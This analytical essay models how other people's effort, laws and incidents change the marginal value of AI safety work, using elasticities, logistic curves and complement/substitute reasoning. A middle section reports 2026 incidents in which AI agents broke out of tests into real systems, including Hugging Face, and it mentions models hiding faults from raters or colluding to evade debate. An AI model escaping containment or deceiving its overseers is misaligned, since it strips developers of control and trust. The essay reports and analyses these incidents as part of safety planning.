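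Cotton-Barratt also found lower elasticities in some simple spreadsheet models. One had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, with people working on all the unsolved problems at once. Doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced marginal value by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, an elasticity of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, an elasticity of about 0.9. Returns diminished more slowly in both cases because, as problems were solved, people divided their effort among fewer of them. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is an artefact of the model, since real fields usually find more questions as they grow.

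Safety research is young, which is a reason to consider elasticities below 1. But none of this evidence compares the same field under different laws, and it measures discoveries instead of reductions in risk. Anyone making an estimate for safety work should therefore try a range of elasticities, perhaps from 0.5 to 1, and check whether the conclusion holds across that range.

### The logistic success curve

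With any positive elasticity, an extra year is worth less the more others do, but this need not be true when success is very unlikely to begin with. Yudkowsky made the point in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a start-up that wants to build trading drones but doesn't take security seriously. An investor suggests that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points, and that the odds against this project are about 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which still leaves practically no chance. The same fivefold improvement would take a project with a 15 per cent chance of success to 47 per cent.

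On a logistic success curve, each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Extra work therefore raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). A contribution that adds 0.1 to the log-odds raises p by about half a percentage point when p is 5 per cent, 2.5 points when p is 50 per cent and half a point when p is 95 per cent.

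Other people's effort therefore raises the value of an extra year when the chance of success is below 50 per cent, because it moves the world towards the steep middle of the curve. Above 50 per cent, it lowers that value by moving the world towards the flat top. Suppose the problem in the worked example is so hard that the chance of success is 1 per cent with others' 100 researcher-years and 50 per cent with 900. The coordinated world then accounts for 99 per cent of the expected value. If the problem is easier, with a 50 per cent chance at 100 researcher-years and 99 per cent at 900, the coordinated world's share is 12 per cent.

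Much depends on whether a unit of work really adds the same amount to the log-odds however much others have done. If people use the best ideas first, later work may add less. A simple alternative is that doubling total effort doubles the odds of success, so that

p = E / (E + H)

where H is the effort that would give an even chance. On this curve the elasticity is 2p. It is close to 0 in nearly hopeless worlds, 1 when success and failure are equally likely, and close to 2 in nearly safe worlds. Others' effort never raises the value of an extra year, but it hardly lowers it while success remains unlikely. In the worked example, the two worlds contribute equally if H is about 840 researcher-years. For harder problems the coordinated world matters more, and for easier ones the uncoordinated world does.

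Yudkowsky thinks AI alignment is near the bottom of the logistic curve. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that practically all of the difficulty is in getting from near-certain catastrophe to any real chance of survival, and that reducing the risk to under 5 per cent would then take only slightly more effort. Similarly, on the logistic curve, going from odds of a million to one against success to even odds takes a gain of 13.8 in log-odds, while going from there to 95 per cent takes another 2.9. If he is right, then even with thousands of people working on safety, each person's work may still make the next person's more valuable.

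### Uncertainty about the odds

Nobody knows where on the curve a given world lies, and this uncertainty lowers the expected value of extra work. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) explains why using the example of a campaign to pass a city council bill. In one case, the councillors are undecided and the bill has an even chance of passing. In the other, the mayor has already decided, most councillors will follow, and the campaigners don't know which side the mayor is on. They would still put the chance at 50 per cent, but lobbying is less likely to change the result.

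Let p̄ be the average of the probabilities that someone considers possible for a world, weighted by how likely each is. If a contribution adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the true probability, its expected effect is proportional to

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how far the possible probabilities spread around their average. If the true chance is definitely 50 per cent, this comes to 0.25. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 99 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent but the result is 0.0099, about 25 times lower. If it is either 0 or 100 per cent, extra work has no effect at all.

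In the worked example, uncertainty about others' effort raised the contribution's value instead of lowering it. The effects differ because 1/effort curves upwards and p(1 − p) curves downwards.

How much to subtract depends on the spread. Forethought argues that a radically uncertain person should spread their belief over orders of magnitude in the odds. Treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would make a chance between 45 and 55 per cent a thousand times more plausible than one below 1 in 10,000, which seems overconfident. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to express ignorance about a probability, puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Its mean is 50 per cent and its variance is 0.125, so uncertainty halves the expected effect of extra work.

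Forethought applies the model to the chance that humanity achieves a mostly great future if it survives. With the author's best-guess numbers, uncertainty reduces the expected effect of extra work by about 60 per cent, and by less for work on survival itself, where there is more evidence about the odds. The author was surprised by how small these reductions were, even for distributions that put most of their weight near the extremes. The calculation also assumes that contributions add as much to the log-odds in hopeless worlds as in hopeful ones, which isn't true of, for example, a treaty campaign that would be persuasive only where governments were already sympathetic.

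### Worlds where ordinary engineering is enough

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used a similar argument in a 2022 essay on worlds where iterative design fails. Iterative design means trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argued that humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where this works for AI, so people who want to improve the odds should mostly work on worlds where it doesn't.

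Wentworth's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training an AI model with people's ratings of its answers. Customers complain about faults they can see, so companies have commercial reasons to train those faults away even without help from safety researchers. He concluded that safety research on the method adds nothing even in worlds where the method works. In those worlds, others' effort has already brought the chance of success close to 1. He also thought the method could do harm by teaching models to hide faults from the people who rate their answers.

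A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had divided worlds into two kinds and left out those in between. In some worlds, human feedback might work only because researchers had studied it in advance. In others, it might fail, but researchers who found the failures early could develop something better. Wentworth accepted that he was making a substantive claim about how common these middle worlds are. He thought iterative design would very likely fail. If it didn't, he expected ordinary engineering to be enough by itself, because humanity was unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin.

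The critic replied that people might still do the most good by working on the middle worlds, even if these made up 5 per cent of all worlds rather than 50. The logistic curve supports this up to a point. Suppose success has an even chance in the middle 5 per cent of worlds and a 0.1 per cent chance in the other 95 per cent, the hard worlds. The same gain in log-odds is then worth 13 times as much in the middle worlds, even after allowing for how rare they are. The two would be worth the same if the chance of success in the hard worlds were about 1.3 per cent.

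Another commenter argued that worlds where iterative design fails deserve attention only if people can make progress in them. Technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so there may be little to gain where that doesn't work. Wentworth answered that researchers can sometimes turn a hidden problem into a visible one and then iterate on it. He gave this as the main reason to value interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

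Wentworth's best reply to the argument from middle worlds is that the same amount of work produces different gains in different worlds. He doubted that doing slightly more of what companies already do is ever the most useful option, because the remaining risks will mostly be ones that the usual methods handle badly. In the example above, the hard worlds are the better target if a year of research on hidden faults adds more than 13 times as much to the log-odds there as a year of research on human feedback adds in the middle worlds. The disagreement is therefore about how much each kind of research achieves as well as how common each kind of world is.

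A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, disputes how hopeless the hard worlds are. It asks whether a very careful group could start with a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it accepts correction reliably. The post estimates a 25 per cent chance of ruin from sudden jumps in ability, 50 per cent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. With that chance of success, extra work is worth about 40 per cent of its maximum on the logistic curve. But the estimate assumes great caution and no competitive pressure, so the chance would be lower in a race between companies.

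Wentworth agreed that success was unlikely but thought the post was still too hopeful. He wrote that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own thoughts for signs of disobedience without making it do so. He also thought that people who rely on such indirect evidence often misunderstand what they are measuring, and may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. If so, a group could work for years without knowing whether its changes had made the AI safer, and its effort might add nothing to the log-odds.

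## Why favourable conditions and other people's effort tend to arrive together

In the worked example, the coordinated world had nine times as many researcher-years as the uncoordinated one. A law or treaty can bring in some of the additional researchers directly, by creating jobs for them. But favourable conditions and other people's effort can also occur together because something else causes both.

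Suppose there is an even chance of a serious, visible AI incident in the next few years. If it happens, a law requiring audits has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and 500 people work on auditing. If it doesn't, the law has a 10 per cent chance, and 100 people work on auditing. On average, 433 people work on auditing in the worlds where the law passes and 243 in the worlds where it fails, even though the law has no effect on how many people do this work.

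Once the incident has happened, this correlation disappears, because 500 people are working whether or not the law passes. Anyone estimating others' effort therefore needs to know which common causes have already had their effect and which are still uncertain.

### Common causes

When an AI system does harm that outsiders can see, people become more aware of the risk. Legislators find new rules easier to justify and companies have less reason to resist them, so the payoff condition becomes more likely. News of the harm also leads companies to search their own systems for similar faults. This mostly brings in people who can prevent a repeat, such as security engineers and specialists in monitoring AI systems. Far fewer people may join the researchers who study dangers that haven't yet appeared.

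Commercial incentives can make a safety method more likely to be used even without a law, because a company that fears losing customers or staff may adopt it voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how this works in recruitment. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

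This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the incentive may favour whatever practices recruits happen to mention. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates will cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, giving its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. Commercial incentives also lead mainly to in-house work on faults that customers, staff or journalists can recognise.

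In the worked example, such incentives would affect the uncoordinated world most. Suppose they triple the chance that the method is used there, from 10 to 30 per cent, but also triple others' effort, from 100 to 300 researcher-years. With logarithmic returns, that world still contributes 0.0007 to the expected value of an extra year of work on the method, so the extra year is worth no more than before.

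More time before advanced AI arrives also helps both sides. Governments and companies have longer to act, while experienced researchers can train new ones and donors can build organisations that can spend large sums well. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued, eight more years would multiply its resources by between two and six. More time should therefore favour work that depends on training people and building institutions.

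Time won't bring equal effort to every problem, however. Forethought expects institutions to respond best to dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by extreme concentrations of power, damage to society's ability to form accurate beliefs, and the corruption of human values. By this reasoning, a researcher who works on the last of these in a slow world should expect fewer people to join the effort than one who works on pandemics.

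Legal duties have the most direct effect, as in the auditing example. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises the duties Amodei wants legislators to impose. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training or release. These duties would mainly create work for testers, auditors and people who write risk assessments.

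Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety and security work once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Such a rule slows development, which would give human safety researchers more time to contribute, but they would also have the most capable AI system yet working on the same problems.

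### Forces that weaken or reverse the link

Rules can also make people complacent. Legislators may turn to other matters after passing a law, and a company may treat the legal minimum as all that safety requires. Amodei and thezvi both want companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI legislation. Without that liability, a company would have less reason to fix a danger that the rules don't cover. Complacency would reduce other people's effort while conditions stayed favourable, so an extra contribution could be worth more after the law passes than the initial surge of interest suggests.

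Government money may partly replace private money. If a government starts a $100 million safety programme and donors respond by moving $60 million to other causes, total spending rises by only $40 million. The link reverses only if donors withdraw more than the government adds. But even a partial withdrawal can change what work gets done, for example if the donors had been paying for independent criticism of government policy.

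A large field may also spend much of its time on compliance. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI law, SB 53, alongside the safety policy it applies to itself. He thinks this shows that the company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. The legal document may still be useful, but counting the people who prepare such documents could exaggerate others' effort.

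If 80 per cent of the 900 researcher-years in the worked example's coordinated world went into paperwork that did nothing for safety, only 180 researcher-years of relevant effort would remain. The coordinated world's share of the expected value would then rise from 28 to 66 per cent. The field would be less crowded than it looked, with plenty of room for someone willing to do the substantive work.

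Effort may also grow because a problem is proving hard. In its assessment of its models' security incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. It has added tests and renewed its efforts to fix training environments that reward bad behaviour, though it expects this work to become harder as models advance. When effort grows for this reason, a rising number of researchers is a sign that the problem is far from solved.

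Suppose that doubling total effort doubles the odds of success, and that a problem needs 2,000 researcher-years for an even chance. If bad news raises others' effort from 100 to 500 researcher-years, the value of an extra year falls by only about 30 per cent, compared with 80 per cent under logarithmic returns. If the bad news comes in a world without a law or a treaty, effort will rise there too, which narrows the gap between that world and the coordinated one.

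### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic's response is the clearest evidence that a visible incident can increase effort elsewhere. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the company began reviewing records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The earliest incident it found had gone unnoticed since April.

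Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. Anthropic had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its internal tests. For several weeks it paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. During the pauses, its staff built software to detect and block attempts to escape a test, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the post.

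OpenAI also invested in containment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. But in September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models.

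That pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

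Anthropic's largest staff move of the spring began in early April, so it can't be a response to Hugging Face. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic said it made the move mainly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its staff were using so many autonomous agents that older security methods were no longer enough.

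Growing AI capabilities may have been a common cause, since they made serious incidents more likely and gave companies reasons to prepare before any became public. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but nobody can check that by looking only at the incidents that happened.

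### Calls to slow down and what followed

Company staff also called for conditions that would make a slowdown possible. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The statement doesn't mention Hugging Face, so the signatures don't simply measure the reaction to it.

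In September the calls spread to the heads of the companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence. A few days later, on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The resignation, a series of security failures and faster technical progress all came within a few months, and the companies' statements aren't enough to separate their effects.

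Agreement on the need to slow down did not produce a binding way to do it. Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* identify domestic and international competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. A company can reassign its engineers within weeks, but a coordinated slowdown needs rivals and governments to act together. Other people's effort can therefore rise well before the payoff condition holds, or even if it never does.

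More voluntary measures followed in the months after September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

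If that is right, neither the spring staff move nor the winter delay was a direct response to a public incident, though the events of the summer may still have changed what Anthropic considered safe enough. Anthropic had other reasons to appear careful. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

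The slowdown was also incomplete. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after the September calls. Anthropic released two in November. Smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A safety project that needs several years of slower development can't rely on one company's voluntary six-week delay.

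### Which kinds of work grew

Most of the growth that the companies describe in detail was in security, containment, monitoring and the repair of training environments. One would expect such work to grow after AI agents have escaped from tests, and companies can start it quickly with engineers they already employ. Independent evaluation gained too, because Anthropic began working with outside evaluators inside the company. But thezvi argues that AI companies haven't given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

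Growth in other areas is harder to establish. Anthropic's November figures combine alignment research with security, monitoring and safeguards, so they don't show how many people moved to each. In its August post, the company supported the staff's call for coordinated pacing but promised only to say more later about how it would contribute. Alignment research and work on treaties may have grown too, but the surge in security work isn't a reliable estimate of how many new colleagues researchers in those areas can expect.

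The July incident also affects how anyone should choose a project afterwards. A team planning in December 2026 to build a new tool for containing AI agents should expect AI companies to be working on similar tools with or without a new law, because the incident's first effects have already happened. A law could still bring in more people, but the team should count only this additional effort when it compares worlds with and without the law.

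### How large the safety field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a baseline from before the incidents. It estimates full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

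Technical work doubled in three years, while non-technical work appears to have grown fivefold. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also fits a trend of about 30 per cent a year to the non-technical field. At that rate, a field of 500 people in 2025 would have had about 230 in 2022, more than twice the earlier estimate. Some of the apparent growth may come from better counting of existing organisations.

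In the analysis, non-technical work grew faster from around 2023, soon after ChatGPT made many more people aware of AI. This fits the idea that greater awareness leads to more policy work, although a steady trend also fits the data from 2010 to 2025 well.

The count ends before the 2026 incidents, and the field would probably have kept growing without them. Doubling in three years means growth of about 26 per cent a year, which would take technical research from 600 people in 2025 to about 760 in 2026. A later count would have to be well above 760 to suggest that the incidents brought in more researchers.

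More employees signed the July statement than the analysis counted in the whole safety field a year earlier. But signing takes a few minutes, and most signatories may have gone back to the same work as before. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in April did change their work, and they equal a quarter of the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Adding them to that count would still be a mistake for most purposes. An engineer who restricts access to a company's servers does little that an interpretability researcher would otherwise have done, so the researcher's marginal value may be just as high as before.

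## When other people's effort makes one's own more valuable

Better security makes some research more valuable, so the engineers Anthropic moved to security work in April 2026 may do more than leave room for other researchers. For example, an interpretability researcher might find a way to tell when a model is deceiving its users. A thief who copies the model could run it without that check, so the method would protect people only while the company keeps the model secure.

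Efforts like these are complements. To define the term exactly, let F(x, y) be the good that results when one person supplies effort x and everyone else supplies effort y. The marginal value of x is ∂F/∂x, the rate at which the total grows as x grows. The efforts are complements if this rate rises with y:

∂²F/∂x∂y > 0

Mathematicians call the expression on the left a cross-derivative. If it is negative, the efforts are substitutes, and if it is zero, neither effort affects the marginal value of the other.

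The same is true of whole projects. Suppose a team that finds flaws in AI models would prevent 10 accidents by itself, a team that repairs flaws would prevent 5 by itself, and the two together would prevent 40. Adding the first team then prevents 10 accidents if there is no repair team and 35 if there is one. Adding the repair team prevents 5 without the first team and 30 with it. Each team raises the number of accidents the other's work prevents by 25. Whenever other people's work makes a contribution more valuable, the contribution makes their work more valuable by the same amount.

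Complements can still have diminishing returns. If F is √x × √y, each extra year one person supplies adds less than the year before, but every year adds more when others do more.

### Necessary parts and backup safeguards

Suppose success needs two parts that work or fail independently, with probabilities a and b. The probability of success is

P = a × b

Raising a by 0.01 raises P by 0.002 if b is 0.2 and by 0.008 if b is 0.8. The same improvement is worth four times as much when others have done their part well.

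Other people's effort instead makes one's own less valuable when either of two safeguards is enough to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe then happens only if both fail. If they fail independently, with probabilities f and g, the probability that both fail is f × g. Lowering f by 0.01 therefore lowers the risk by 0.008 if the other safeguard fails 80 per cent of the time, but by only 0.002 if it fails 20 per cent of the time. Engineers describe backups like these as being in parallel, and parts that are all necessary as being in series.

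*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild after a global one. The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of its chances of getting past each layer, given that it has got past the earlier ones. The formula therefore holds even if one weakness tends to defeat all three.

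Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability the available money can halve the most times, instead of comparing absolute reductions. This helps in choosing a layer, but the benefit still depends on what others have done. Halving a 40 per cent risk removes 20 percentage points, but if others have already cut it to 4 per cent, halving it removes only 2.

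They expect returns to diminish within each layer, so a large budget should usually cover all three. An exception is a layer that almost nobody could improve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so it is better to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. The model leaves out interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment.

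Backups are worth much less if they fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. A catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance of that is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection.

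Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, mostly cover each other's gaps. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This may expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the two systems collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not threaten this technique, but a system that learned to deceive early in training might evade it. Both techniques could still fail if training generalises in unexpected ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis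 exploratory, and it remains unclear whether debate works in practice.

Safeguards that cover different dangers can be complements, even though safeguards against the same danger are substitutes. This follows from a formula that Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, gives when he extends the layered model to several independent risks, though he doesn't work out the effect of strengthening a single layer. Each risk has its own layers, and humanity survives only if it avoids every risk. The probability of survival is therefore

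(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where each p is the product of the failure probabilities of that risk's layers.

Suppose there are two risks with two layers of defence each, and every layer fails half the time. Each risk has a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, and humanity has a 56 per cent chance of surviving both. Cutting one layer's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the chance of survival by 3.75 percentage points. If somebody else has already halved the failure probability of the other layer against the same risk, the cut adds only 1.9 points. If they have instead halved the failure probability of one layer against the other risk, the cut adds 4.4 points.

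The increase is modest because the other risk started at only 25 per cent. If it had started at 2 per cent, reducing it to 1 per cent would have made work on the first risk only about 1 per cent more valuable. Complementarity between separate risks matters a lot only when the other risks are large.

Howes also considers a constant yearly extinction risk, p. Humanity can expect to survive for 1/p years, and permanently halving p adds another 1/p years. That is 2 extra years if the yearly risk is 50 per cent, but 100 if others have already reduced it to 1 per cent. Measured in expected years, even layers against the same risk are complements, because each one protects a longer future when the others are strong. This depends on the improvement lasting as long as humanity does, and Howes is unsure how far the model applies. Under this model, two people who agree on how the safeguards work can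 still disagree about whether they are complements, if one measures the chance of surviving a particular danger and the other measures expected years of survival.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied similar patterns in public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution, as when many people compete to win one prize for their community.

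Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the total work of its builders, or on the height of its lowest section if attackers can climb over there. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

Under the weakest-link rule, one party's effort can make another's more valuable. Suppose three companies store copies of the same dangerous AI model, and thieves target the company with the worst security. Two companies score 5 out of 10 for security, and the third scores 2. Raising the third company's score to 5 helps, but raising it from 5 to 8 achieves nothing unless the other two also improve.

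Under the best-shot rule, contributions are substitutes. If developers will use only the best method for detecting deception, a method that scores 6 has value if the best alternative scores 4, but not if the alternative scores 7. AI Impacts (2016), a post that applies this kind of classification to friendly AI, gives the example of defence against large asteroids, which one country or coalition can provide for everyone.

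Many cases fall in between, and Hirshleifer (1985) described some of them in a correction to his original article. He ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and giving all the weight to the smallest produces the weakest-link rule. If the weights decline gradually, better security at the safest company still helps, but less than the same improvement at the weakest one.

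The rules also affect how much people choose to contribute. In Varian's model, under the weakest-link rule, each person matches the other's effort until doing more is no longer worthwhile for them. Under the other two rules, usually only the person who gains most relative to their costs contributes, and everyone else free-rides. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments confirming the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

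If AI safety work follows the weakest-link rule, one group's effort gives others a reason to add theirs, so effort should concentrate in worlds where some people are already working hard. But adding participants can also make a weakest-link system less reliable. Varian shows that this happens when people differ in how burdensome they find the effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. Ten more companies with copies of the model would mean ten more places to steal it from, even if each had its own security team.

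### Chains of tasks

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, but it exploded because the cold had made one kind, its O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this example to describe production processes in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Leaving aside the amount of equipment, expected output in his model is proportional to

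q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks and each q is the share of the product's value that a worker is expected to preserve. A q of 0.95 might mean that the worker has a 5 per cent chance of making the product worthless, or that they always reduce its value by 5 per cent.

In a chain of ten tasks, raising one q by 0.01 adds 0.0039 to the product if the other nine are each 0.9, and 0.0091 if they are each 0.99. Kremer uses the positive cross-derivative to explain why skilled people tend to work together. A firm with excellent workers in nine jobs gains the most from an excellent tenth, so it offers that person the highest wage.

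The model assumes that the number of tasks is fixed, that mistakes are independent and that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. Kremer notes that the result changes if two people share a critical task and one serves as a backup, as a second pilot does. Their skills then become substitutes, and it is best to pair the most skilled pilots with the least skilled.

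Someone choosing which world to prepare for is in a similar position. If their work is one necessary task in a chain, it does the most good in worlds where other people do their tasks well, whereas a backup does the most good where other people are likely to fail.

Kremer's assumption about quality is also a reason to be careful with head counts. Nine hundred researcher-years of poor work on the other tasks wouldn't make an extra year more valuable, and could make it less valuable if the newcomers made more mistakes than the people already there.

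### The worked example with complements

Suppose the contribution in the worked example is one necessary part of a safety system, and other people supply the second part, whose quality grows with the square root of their effort. The marginal value of an extra year is then proportional to the square root of others' effort, which is 30 in the coordinated world and 10 in the uncoordinated one. The probabilities and chances of use stay the same.

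| World | Probability | Chance of use | Others' effort (researcher-years) | Marginal value | Probability × chance of use × marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 900 | 30 | 7.2 |
| Uncoordinated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.7 |

The expected value is 7.9, in arbitrary units that aren't comparable with the earlier 0.00097. Multiplying the average chance of use, 0.31, by the average marginal value, 16, gives only 4.96. The difference, +2.94, is the correlation term. Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate 37 per cent too low here, whereas with logarithmic returns it made the estimate too high by a factor of 2.35.

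The coordinated world now accounts for 91 per cent of the expected value, compared with 28 per cent under logarithmic returns. Even if the work were as likely to be used without coordination as with it, the less probable coordinated world would still account for 56 per cent of the value. A team that assumes other people's effort makes its own less valuable, when the opposite is true, could therefore prepare for the wrong world.

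In this case, wasted effort by others lowers the value of an extra year instead of raising it. If 80 per cent of the 900 researcher-years go into useless paperwork, as in the earlier example, the expected value falls from 7.9 to 3.9, because the other part of the system is in worse condition than it would be if all 900 years were useful.

The square-root relation can't continue indefinitely if quality means the probability that the other part works. If that probability is 20 per cent with 100 researcher-years and 60 per cent with 900, it reaches 100 per cent with 2,500. Further effort by others would not change the value of an extra year.

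### Which efforts complement each other

Other people's work tends to make one's own more valuable when the two are of different kinds, because most safety measures need several things to go right. Work of the same kind tends to be a substitute, since people find the same flaws or compete for the same users.

One example is the work of developing a safety technique and the work of getting it adopted. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. One of the most promising techniques they studied is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain observations and answer questions but don't pursue goals. They expect such systems to perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies would probably refuse to build them. Research on the technique is worth more if public funding or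 political pressure makes someone willing to build them anyway, and the political work is worth more if a good technique exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that developing better tools does little by itself to get people to adopt good practices. It adds that some incidents may continue even though established methods could prevent them.

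The expected-value formula already accounts for adoption through the chance that the work is used. If other people's lobbying raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.8, also raising the work's marginal value because of that lobbying would count it twice. The square-root relation in the worked example applies only to other kinds of help, such as repairing the flaws that audits find.

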